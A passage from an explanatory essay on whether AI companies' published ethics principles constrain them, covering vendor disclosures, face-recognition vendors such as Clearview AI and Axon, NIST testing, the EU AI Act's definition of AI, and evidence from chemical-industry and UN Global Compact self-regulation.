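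The numerical example assumed that careful companies are eager to disclose their results, but a company with excellent test results may keep them vague to protect its methods, so a poor answer is weak evidence that a vendor is careless. Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. Their sample probably makes the industry look more open than it is, because vendors that deal with a coalition devoted to responsible AI have more reason than most to cooperate.

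Still, the seven substantive answers on training data distinguish those vendors from the others, which a slogan could not do. Kuehnert and colleagues advise cities to treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to add audits, pilots or tests of their own. One vendor, for example, wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A city could ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the software.

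Buyers who do find out that a company has exaggerated may not hold it against the company. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested this with 401 Americans and a fictional health insurer. Participants imagined coming across an insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. A few months later they fell ill, the insurer paid less than they had expected, and they learned whether it had really used AI to calculate their coverage. They then rated the company on seven-point scales:

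| What the insurer claimed | What it did | Attitude towards it | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare each dishonest insurer with the honest one that made the same claim. Falsely boasting about AI had no significant effect. Falsely denying its use lowered attitudes by 1.27 points, a large effect of 0.97 standard deviations, and lowered the likelihood of renewing by 1.11 points. A sense of betrayal appeared to explain at least part of the difference. The researchers suggest that people have come to expect companies to boast about AI, which is what one would predict if such claims had stopped being informative.

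The table allows another reading, though. Of the two insurers that did not use AI, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower on attitude than the one that told the truth. Boasting may hurt a company's image after all, or participants may have disliked any insurer that advertised its AI. The honest company without AI stands out for its good rating, while the other three are fairly close together. The experiment also tested claims about using AI, not claims about ethics. People reacted more strongly to a false denial of using AI, and they might react the same way to a company that falsely called itself responsible, because it too would have hidden something they cared about.

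An outsider who can't inspect the product can ask about the company instead. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, do this for ethics offices, the departments or councils that a company says keep its AI in line with its values. They regard an office without power over the rest of the company as merely symbolic, a form of what organisational researchers call decoupling. Drawing on a 1971 theory of organisations, they say a powerful office deals with real uncertainties, is hard to replace and is so central that the company's main work would soon suffer without it.

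In their view, Google's outside ethics council failed this test. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019, to help carry out its AI Principles, and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. The members were unpaid volunteers who would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams could have ignored their advice, so by this standard the council would have been symbolic even if it had survived.

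Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade propose questions that a journalist, regulator or researcher could ask any company. Can the ethics office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? What is its budget? Who can dismiss its members? They argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on an obligation to answer. Detailed, favourable evidence gives outsiders good reason to think the office is real, while a refusal to answer gives them some reason to suspect ethics washing but doesn't prove it.

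These questions help to tell careful companies from careless ones, because a careless company can easily copy a principle but would find it harder to produce records of a launch that its ethics office had stopped. The vendors' fears about competitors do make their silence weaker evidence against them. But those fears explain a refusal to describe training methods much better than a refusal to say whether the ethics office has ever blocked anything. Biddle and his co-authors acknowledge that the approach has limits, since a powerful office may still have too little money, apply its principles only when convenient or help to cover up misconduct. The approach also suits large companies best, because a vendor with ten employees is unlikely to have an ethics office.

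### Making the words precise later

Defenders of vague principles can reply that agreement often has to come before precision. The OECD's adherents could hardly have agreed on a single measure of fairness in 2019, but agreeing on the word gave later lawmakers a starting point. The OECD's definition of an AI system is a good test of this reply, because the European Union largely adopted it in its AI Act of 2024.

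In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. In 2023 it dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, added "content" to the possible outputs and wrote that a system "infers" how to produce them. The EU AI Act follows the later version closely. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) quotes the Act as covering machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. These systems must infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) describes this definition as flexible and inspired by the OECD's.

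So a phrase from soft law now helps determine which companies have legal duties, as we would expect if the reply is right, but the phrase may still be imprecise. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) identifies inference and autonomy as the features that separate AI from traditional software with predetermined outputs. These features are enough to classify the easy cases. A program that gives applicants two points for every year of experience, because a manager chose that rule, is ordinary software, while one that learned from thousands of past decisions how to rank applicants is an AI system. A formula with five weights that someone once fitted to old hiring data in a spreadsheet falls somewhere in between.

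*Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which users often struggled to decide whether the definition covered a system. In February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, the European Commission published guidelines on the definition. These exclude certain systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously, but do not define "limited capacity". That phrase is also vague, though it probably leaves fewer products in doubt than the definition alone.

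For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 legal, technical and policy documents. They traced most definitions in laws and standards back to the OECD. They credit this with some international harmonisation, but argue that the OECD's revisions made existing ambiguities worse, especially about the boundary between an AI system and the model inside it. The AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so a vendor that adapts a laboratory's model to screen job applicants needs to know whether it has changed the model or the system.

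Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and that a system is the model plus other components, such as an interface. By that definition, a vendor changes the model if it retrains the parameters, but only the system if it just rewrites the instructions it gives the model. The definition is precise enough to use, but it is a proposal by researchers and came seven years after the OECD's first definition.

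The reply therefore holds for words that enter a statute, where regulators and courts can settle doubtful cases and companies have a reason to bring them. Nobody settles such cases for "responsible AI" in a brochure. The definition of an AI system is also an easier test than most, because it imposes no duties of its own.

Fairness is harder, and New York City has tried to make it measurable. Its law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits that report figures including the "impact ratio", which Kuehnert and colleagues contrast with the FactSheet's open questions. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. In the invented example, the tool that chose exactly the qualified people would score 0.4, because it selected 20% of one group and 50% of the other. The tool that took 35 from each group would score a perfect 1.0 despite making at least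 30 mistakes. Supporters of the ratio can answer that employers rarely have a neutral record of who was qualified, so a tool that looks accurate may only be repeating old prejudices. The law sets no minimum score, but employers have to publish the results, so a vendor that called its product fair because it was accurate may now see its customers publish a ratio that makes it look unfair.

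## The case that the words give cover to surveillance products

An employer in New York can learn from a published ratio how a hiring tool treats different groups, but not whether software should rank job applicants at all. Critics of surveillance products think vendors talk about ethics to keep buyers focused on how well a product works rather than on whether to buy it.

Suppose a police department is considering face recognition, and residents object that the police should not be able to identify everyone who walks past a camera. The vendor answers that its software is equally accurate for all races and logs every search, and that only trained officers can use it. All of this may be true, and the police chief can now tell the city council that the department has dealt with the ethical concerns. The department then buys the software without anyone having answered the residents' objection.

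A vendor's principles can give cover to surveillance products even when the vendor means them and acts on them. The argument is strongest against vendors that keep their promises, because police can track people more easily with accurate software.

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argues that policymakers who are unable or unwilling to regulate technology treat ethics as the easy option. Wagner recalls a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly described the company as ethical and blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner does not reject ethics, but he lists six minimum criteria for taking ethical commitments seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

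*Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) examines how technology firms used ethics between 2014 and 2019. Taylor and Dencik observed firms and public events, drew on about 200 interviews from two larger projects, and held eight or nine more (the paper gives both numbers) with activists, corporate ethics staff and others in Europe. They distinguish micro-ethics, which covers how individuals should handle data, from macro-ethics, which covers how society should govern a technology and where it should set limits. For example, an engineer can follow every privacy rule while the company sells the finished product to an agency that abuses it.

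One of Taylor and Dencik's main examples is Palantir, an American company whose data-analysis software is used by police and immigration authorities. Its website emphasised rigorous privacy policies for police systems, but critics of data-driven policing worried more about discrimination and inequality. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, whom they interviewed, compared this use of ethics to building a nuclear missile system and then asking how to miss the schools. Taylor and Dencik conclude that an ethics process can shift attention from whether a project is legitimate to whether it complies with privacy rules, and so "allow contracts to go forward". They do not identify a contract that a customer signed for this reason, so the claim about contracts is their interpretation.

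In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applies the argument to legislation. A government can leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that cost the industry little, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" lets companies support the first two options and oppose a ban. In 2019, San Francisco and three other cities banned face recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a law that required measures such as bias tests.

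Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* warns critics against treating ethics and politics as alternatives. Moral philosophy is a way of evaluating competing policies, so people need it to decide whether a product should exist. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) adds that criticising AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. A council that buys a tracking system because the vendor's principles sound reassuring is also responsible for that choice.

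There is also a practical defence of asking how well a product works. If a police department is going to buy face recognition anyway, residents are better off with accurate software and a log of searches. The disagreement is over whether the department would have bought the software anyway, which is hard to establish.

### How surveillance companies answer criticism

Researchers can observe the industry's sales talk directly at trade shows. For *‘Ethical biometrics’ and the face of the child* (2021), O’Neill, Smith and colleagues attended shows on security and biometrics (technology that identifies people by their bodies) between July 2020 and July 2021. They list seven shows, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and also interviewed people in the industry.

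They found that companies knew about the complaints of racial bias and wanted the public to see face recognition as a way to look after vulnerable people rather than as a police tool. Children featured prominently in this effort. Presenters described using the technology to audit food aid, to detect adults at the US border who falsely claim a child as their own, and to catch under-age gamblers in Australia.

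In these examples the vendors do explain why someone should use the product, but they pick the purposes that are hardest to oppose. A venue that wants to find one under-age gambler has to scan the adults too. O'Neill and colleagues selected the three examples because they featured children, so the study can't show how common the approach is. They studied what sellers said but not how buyers reacted. Protecting children may well be the real purpose of some of these systems.

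Wen and Holweg (2023), in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, compared how four large companies responded to public anger over face recognition. They chose companies that sold the technology through their cloud services and had faced similar criticism, and they left out Apple and Facebook, which used it only in their own products. From 166 press reports and 48 company documents they identified a different type of response at each company:

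| Company | Type of response | What the company did | After the protests of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Deflection | Blamed misuse by customers and faulty tests by researchers | Suspended police use for a year, then indefinitely |
| IBM | Improvement | Retrained its software and released a more varied set of photographs | Stopped selling face recognition |
| Microsoft | Validation | Called for regulation and hired an outside auditor | Said it would not sell to police until federal law regulated the technology |
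| Google | Pre-emption | Published AI principles and held back general-purpose face recognition in 2018 | Repeated that it did not sell the technology |

IBM's response to a finding of bias fits the argument best. In January 2018 researchers at MIT reported that its software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more than 34% of the time. IBM treated this as a fairness problem and tried to correct it by releasing a million photographs of more varied faces, which created a privacy problem because it had taken them from Flickr without users' consent.

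In January 2020, Google welcomed a temporary ban on face recognition that the European Union was considering. One would not expect this from a company using ethics to avoid a ban, but Google had little face-recognition business to lose.

All four companies had stopped or suspended police sales by the end of June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Amazon had kept selling until then, but two years of principles, audits and technical improvements did not protect the companies' police sales once public opposition became strong enough. Giving up the business also cost little. Wen and Holweg report that Amazon's product, Rekognition, brought in about $3 million in 2018, roughly 0.01% of the company's $25.7 billion in cloud revenue. A company that sells only surveillance technology can't give up such sales as easily.

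The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, reviewed the marketing of these specialist vendors. The group does not explain how it chose its examples, and they are probably among the worst. Flock, which sells cameras that read license plates, claimed to have cut burglaries by 70% in San Marino, California, but burglaries there rose in the three years after the city installed the cameras. Flock also took credit for a 43% fall in crime in Dayton, Ohio, that happened before the city had installed any of its cameras. Verkada, another camera company, insisted until 2023 that it did not "do facial recognition", while its cameras checked faces against a watch list.

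Most of these claims, like IntelliVision's, are about what a product does and have nothing to do with ethics. They show that surveillance vendors exaggerate, which deception law can already address. The FTC settled with one company in the review, the weapons-scanner maker Evolv, in November 2024. The review's face recognition examples are more relevant because those vendors used a government agency's tests to answer worries about error and bias.

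### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces, with links, from a database of images the company copied from social media and other websites. In October 2019 a panel of three people tested the software. Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019) wrote in *Accuracy Test Report* that they had used "the same basic methodology" as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in its 2018 test of Amazon's Rekognition.

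The ACLU had used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Clearview's panel searched the company's own database of 2.8 billion images for 834 legislators from Congress, California and Texas. It checked the top two results for each person, found no errors and rated the software 100% accurate across all racial and demographic groups.

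The two tests measured different things. The ACLU counted how often the software matched a politician to somebody else's arrest photograph. Politicians' pictures are widely available online, so Clearview's database almost certainly contained photographs of each of them. The panel therefore learned that the software can find a person who is in the database, but almost nothing about how often it returns a stranger's photograph when the right person is missing, which is how an innocent person can come under suspicion.

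The ACLU raised this objection in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign …*, adding that the technology would end privacy if police used it, "accurate or not". Yet its own 2018 test measured accuracy, and the ACLU describes how lawmakers raised the alarm and cities passed bans after its work on Rekognition. Clearview was therefore answering a question that its critics had made famous. Critics as well as vendors steer the discussion towards performance, which is risky for critics because a later product may have a much lower error rate.

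Through a public records request, Haskins and Mac of BuzzFeed News discovered that Clearview had included the panel's report in a sales pitch to the North Miami police. They found no sign that any of the panel's members had expertise in face recognition. One member, a former chief judge of New York, said a Clearview co-founder he knew had introduced him to the company. He and another member said they had worked unpaid. Clearview removed the ACLU's name from its website on January 28, 2020, after the group complained. Months later, Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, still attached the report to a reply to Senator Edward Markey.

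Clearview then obtained better evidence by submitting its software to NIST, the federal standards institute, which published results in December 2021. The following June, a human rights organisation asked the company about a Georgetown University report alleging that Clearview sold data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement for mass surveillance. Ton-That, then the chief executive, began *Response from Clearview AI* (2022) with accuracy, writing that NIST's tests showed no detectable racial bias and accuracy above 99% for all groups.

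An agency can carry out mass surveillance with perfectly accurate software, so the reply is an example of a vendor answering an objection about purpose with evidence about performance. But Ton-That then addressed purpose too, saying that investigators used the software only after a crime and that the Department of Homeland Security was not using it for immigration at the time.

Clearview AI's published principles, updated in May 2025, are unusually detailed. The company says that it sells only to government agencies, makes police name the type of crime they are investigating, records every search and refuses to support real-time surveillance of any population. An outsider with access to the records could check several of these claims. The company does not mention that it had little choice about limiting its sales to government agencies, because in May 2022 it settled an ACLU lawsuit in Illinois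 by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies.

The principles offer much less on the main objection. Clearview justifies collecting more than 60 billion images by calling them publicly available and comparing itself to other search engines. It names no outside body that could stop a sale, so it doesn't meet Wagner's criterion of independent oversight. It also makes an exception to its accuracy threshold for searches that protect children from crimes by adults. Investigators looking for an abused child may be right to accept more false matches, but Clearview is relaxing its standard for a purpose that vendors like to advertise.

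### What the government's tests measure

NIST tests face recognition software that developers choose to submit, using government photographs such as mugshots and visa pictures. In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. In a one-to-many test, it searches a large gallery for one person, as the police do. In both tests, it can miss the right person (a false negative) or match a stranger (a false positive).

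A score for one-to-one matching is a poor guide to how software will perform in a large search. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, which would be excellent for unlocking a phone. A search of 12 million strangers' photographs would produce 12 false matches on average, and a search of 60 billion would produce 60,000. A developer can set a stricter threshold for large searches, but the software will then miss more of the people it should find.

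Clearview's footnotes define several of its 99% figures as percentages of true positives, which measure how often the software recognises the right person. Wrongful arrests start with false positives. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found the largest racial differences in false positives too. In one-to-one comparisons, many of the algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Clearview's software was not in that study and may do much better. But software could recognise 99% of people in every group and still confuse strangers far more often in one group than in another.

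The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objects that Clearview's claim of "99+%" accuracy for all demographics comes from one-to-one tests, although its product does one-to-many searches. Clearview does report a one-to-many result, 99.85% in a gallery of 12 million photographs, but it doesn't break that result down by group or say how often the software returned a stranger when the right person was not in the gallery. NIST measures that error rate too, so anyone who reads the full results can partly answer the ACLU's question.

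NIST's full results can also show what a vendor's summary leaves out. SAFR, another face-recognition company, cited NIST to support its claim of more than 99% accuracy and advertised that its software could identify faces at difficult angles. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, NIST had found the software only 14% accurate on photographs taken in profile.

NIST's tests do not cover how a company gathered its images or what the police do with a match. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 for building an illegal database, and a perfect test score would not have made the database legal. In November 2022, five months after Ton-That wrote that he knew of no wrongful arrest involving Clearview, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent nearly a week in jail. The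 New York Times reported that the Louisiana sheriff's office seeking his arrest had a contract with one face-recognition vendor, Clearview.

Clearview's principles require a trained officer to review each possible match and at least one other person to check it. The rule is sensible, but people can repeat the software's mistake. In a letter to Clearview, Markey (2023) cited the arrest in Detroit of a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police had used another company's software, and the robbery victim then picked her photograph out of a lineup. Software that searches millions of faces tends to find people who look like the suspect, so a witness may easily make the same error.

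### Axon and face recognition on body cameras

Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use ethically. Axon agreed not to sell such a product at that time. This is probably the best evidence against the view that corporate ethics only provides cover, because the board considered whether the product should exist and the company followed its advice.

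The board had less success with weapons. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The threat of public resignations, together with wider criticism, probably did more than the vote to stop the drones. But members can use that threat only once, and those who left could no longer advise the company on anything else.

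In December 2025 Axon returned to face recognition. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial in which about 50 officers wore Axon cameras that could compare faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people, according to the Associated Press. The list included people police had flagged as violent or armed and people wanted for serious crimes. Staff would review the results later, so officers would not learn of a match on the street. Smith described the trial as early research into how the technology performs and what safeguards it needs. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or evidence of a benefit.

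The board's 2019 advice had prevented a product for about six years, but its stated objection was that the software was unreliable. Once the software improved, Axon could reopen the matter without contradicting the advice. Better software would have been less likely to satisfy a board that objected to identifying passers-by at all, though Axon might not have followed that advice. The trial's safeguards are meaningful, since an officer who receives no alert can't act on a false match. But they don't settle whether a police camera should scan the faces of people who aren't suspected of anything.

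### Sales that companies refused

Microsoft said in April 2019 that it had rejected a request from a California police agency to put face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. It feared that the police would disproportionately stop innocent women and members of minorities. The agency remained free to ask another vendor. Later that year California's legislature banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years, which closed that market to every vendor.

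Microsoft had invested in AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company. In October 2019 the press reported that a secret programme to watch Palestinians in the West Bank used AnyVision's software. Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to audit AnyVision against Microsoft's principles for face recognition. Wen and Holweg report that the audit found no mass surveillance programme, but that Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped investing in other companies' face recognition.

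A favourable audit would have given Microsoft cover to keep its investment, so the sale is evidence that it wanted more than a good report. The sale did much less for Palestinians, because it did not stop the use of AnyVision's software at checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank, which the audit had confirmed. Microsoft said that a minority investor had too little control over a company selling such sensitive technology, but by selling its stake it gave up the influence it had. AnyVision raised $235 million from other investors in 2021. Microsoft mainly prevented its own money from going to similar companies.

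Paravision, an American face-recognition company, makes the strongest promise of this kind. It describes its AI as "ethically trained and conscientiously sold". Senior staff review each proposed use, the company keeps a list of countries where it will not do business, and it says it has declined many opportunities since late 2020. It will not sell to police, defence or intelligence agencies outside the United States, its close allies and other democracies. These commitments address whether to sell, but Paravision does not say how many opportunities it declined or name any customer, so outsiders cannot tell how much business it gave up or whether the same buyers went elsewhere.

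Under its earlier name, Everalbum, Paravision ran a photo-storage app, and the FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping pictures after people had closed their accounts. In a settlement announced in January 2021, the company agreed to delete the photographs and the algorithms it had built from them. It introduced its review of sales at about the same time. It may have learned from the case or wanted to repair its reputation, and the timing fits either explanation.

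### Evidence of intent

Paravision's principles and its earlier conduct do not together prove that the company meant to distract anyone. Better evidence would be companies admitting such a purpose or being caught removing the question of a ban from a discussion.

In a November statement to a group of senators, *Statement from Hoan Ton-That, CEO Clearview AI* (2023), Ton-That recalled public concern about police misuse, bias and privacy and wrote that the company "worked hard to engage and assuage the fears". His first example was the NIST test, so Clearview did use the test partly to reassure people. Proving that a product is accurate is a legitimate way to calm fears that it isn't, but the test could not address the loss of privacy. Ton-That's other examples, a mandatory form before each search and tools for auditing officers, were at least aimed at misuse.

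Palantir was more open about a business purpose, though its audience was employees rather than customers. Courtney Bowman, who helped run its privacy and civil liberties team, told Taylor and Dencik in 2018 that the ethics process helped the company hire people "who otherwise would be unwilling to engage with us". He denied that it was lip service and described a credible effort. When asked whether the team or the company's outside advisers could veto a project, he said he "wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto". A process that helps recruit doubtful engineers but can't stop a contract makes contested work easier to carry out, even if everyone is sincere.

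The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that five technology companies had founded. In private messages quoted in Ochigame's account in The Intercept, Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained to a hedge-fund executive that the partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame also describes a meeting in early 2019 at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

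This is good evidence that insiders saw the effect, but both men said they had started with better intentions, and Ito attributed the change to "the trajectory that these things take". Ochigame was not a neutral witness, since he had campaigned against the jail algorithms and wanted the lab to leave the partnership. The case is also not the best example of commercial deflection, because by his account none of the partnership's major companies sold such tools.

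Thomas Metzinger gives the most direct account of companies accepting principles about how to use AI while keeping a ban out of an official text. Metzinger, the philosopher who said that industry cultivates ethical debates to gain time, served on the expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Taylor and Dencik quote his testimony to the European Parliament that the group spent months drafting "non-negotiable red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. By his account, which is only one participant's version, industry members then insisted that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appear in the document.

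The tactic eventually stopped working. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Responsible application of artificial intelligence to surveillance* (Clarke, 2022) dismissed the proposal as so full of exemptions that it would be window-dressing. The version the EU adopted in 2024 was stricter in one respect relevant to Clearview. Since February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, however accurate the resulting searches are.

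## Whether a published code predicts conduct: evidence from other industries

The three views differ on whether a published promise predicts how a company behaves, and whether the company keeps that promise when doing so is expensive. Researchers can test both questions. If borrowed wording creates obligations, companies that publish principles should behave better than companies that don't. If the words are empty, publishing them should make no difference. If they give cover, the companies with the most to hide should be especially keen to publish. Most AI principles are less than ten years old, but American chemical companies have shared a written code since 1989, and researchers have spent decades comparing what companies in older industries promise with what they do.

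### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Much of this research starts from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), an article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because society expects respectable organisations to have them, whether or not the policies help with the work. Following such a policy to the letter can be slow and expensive, so managers keep it on paper while staff carry on as before, a practice known as decoupling. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection and to count whatever is easy to count. A hospital can report how many patients it treated without saying how many it cured, and an AI company could report how many engineers took its ethics course.

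Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, since directors may believe in a policy that the engineers have never read. A policy that at first exists only on paper can also begin to affect conduct later, for example if the person hired to run it gains influence.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that courts can come to accept symbolic compliance as real. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out how employers had to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures, only some of which worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat such a procedure as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, without examining whether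 the procedure worked.

Two 1998 US Supreme Court rulings on sexual harassment show how a written policy can help an employer in court even if it doesn't work in practice. Under these rulings, an employer can often defend itself against a claim about a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. A good procedure deserves that credit, but a judge who looks only at the staff handbook won't find out whether the employee kept quiet because earlier complaints led nowhere.

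This is a problem for the view that companies are bound by the official wording they borrow. Texas, for example, offers a legal defense to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance. If judges there came to accept a folder of risk assessments as substantial compliance, companies could qualify for the defense with paperwork that might have no effect on their products.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

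Chemical companies wrote their code to win back public trust. Gas from a Union Carbide plant had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

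Like most AI principles, the codes set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much. It could technically comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

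King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that federal law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference is uncertain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a stricter test that depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. But none of their analyses showed members improving faster.

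The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped companies outside it more than its members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

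Dirtier companies may have joined because the principles gave them cover, but they also had the most to learn from the programme's workshops. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all follow the same code. The phrase "committed to responsible AI" had the same effect in the invented example of 100 vendors. King and Lenox add that the association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could improve by changing public opinion even if emissions stayed the same.

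### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact resembles official AI principles even more closely. The UN launched it in 2000, and its ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption come from international agreements. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. It must publish an annual report on its progress, but nobody verifies the report, and the UN expels only companies that fail to submit one. Until 2009 a company could miss its reports for four years before being expelled. Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, defended the low barrier to entry, saying it let companies with serious problems join and learn from others.

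Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether members learned. They followed 2,950 large American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 joined the Compact, and used ratings that a commercial research firm compiled for investors. These ratings list strengths, such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from concerns, such as hazardous waste or major controversies over labour in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash regard most strengths as cheap to acquire and most concerns as expensive to fix. An earlier study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel supports this distinction on environmental matters. It found that a company's concerns were associated with its past and future pollution, while its strengths were not.

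Members differed from other companies before they joined, so Berliner and Prakash compared the change in each member's ratings after joining with the change at non-members over the same years. They repeated this with smaller groups, matching each member with five companies of similar size and profits. The table gives the extra change among members, in standard deviations. A rise in concerns means worse performance.

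| Comparison group | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Similar companies in any industry | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar companies in the same broad sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |

The first row amounts to roughly one extra strength and half an extra concern per member. So the companies added policies and programmes after joining, but their record on the costly problems got worse relative to other companies.

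Membership might attract journalists and analysts, who then find more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found closer scrutiny of members' strengths, but did not detect closer scrutiny of their concerns. It is harder to rule out that companies join when they expect trouble. A company that knows a labour scandal is coming might sign up beforehand, and its concerns would then rise for reasons unrelated to the Compact. Berliner and Prakash tried to isolate the effect of membership by using the number of other companies in the same sector that had joined. But a sector-wide scandal could both push those companies to join and damage the ratings of the company under study.

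The results are therefore strong evidence that joining did not improve members' conduct on expensive matters, and weaker evidence that it made their conduct worse. They cover only 42 members, all large and American, so they may not apply elsewhere. They do suggest that rating AI companies by counting their policies could measure the steps that cost them little.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

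Companies sometimes do keep voluntary promises. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied plants that committed to police themselves in this way and found that those plants later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). The evidence was strong for plants with clean records, but the researchers found no such improvement at plants with poor ones.

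Toffel and Short also found evidence that regulators eased their scrutiny of self-policing plants, but again only for plants with clean records. These regulators could look up a plant's history, and promises did not seem to fool them or provide the cover that critics of AI principles worry about. Buyers of AI rarely have a comparable history to consult.

A later study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), used data on industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to examine what makes plants keep a commitment to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had a poor compliance record. Plants that committed without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through than those that committed under threat.

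Short and Toffel attribute this last result to motivation. A company that volunteers may care about the goal, whereas one that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away. Regulators may also have threatened plants they already had good reason to distrust. Either way, the results favour inspecting plants often over extracting a promise from them in place of punishment. An AI company that signs a pledge while legislators are considering a law is arguably more like the threatened plants than the volunteers.

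### Codes of ethics inside companies

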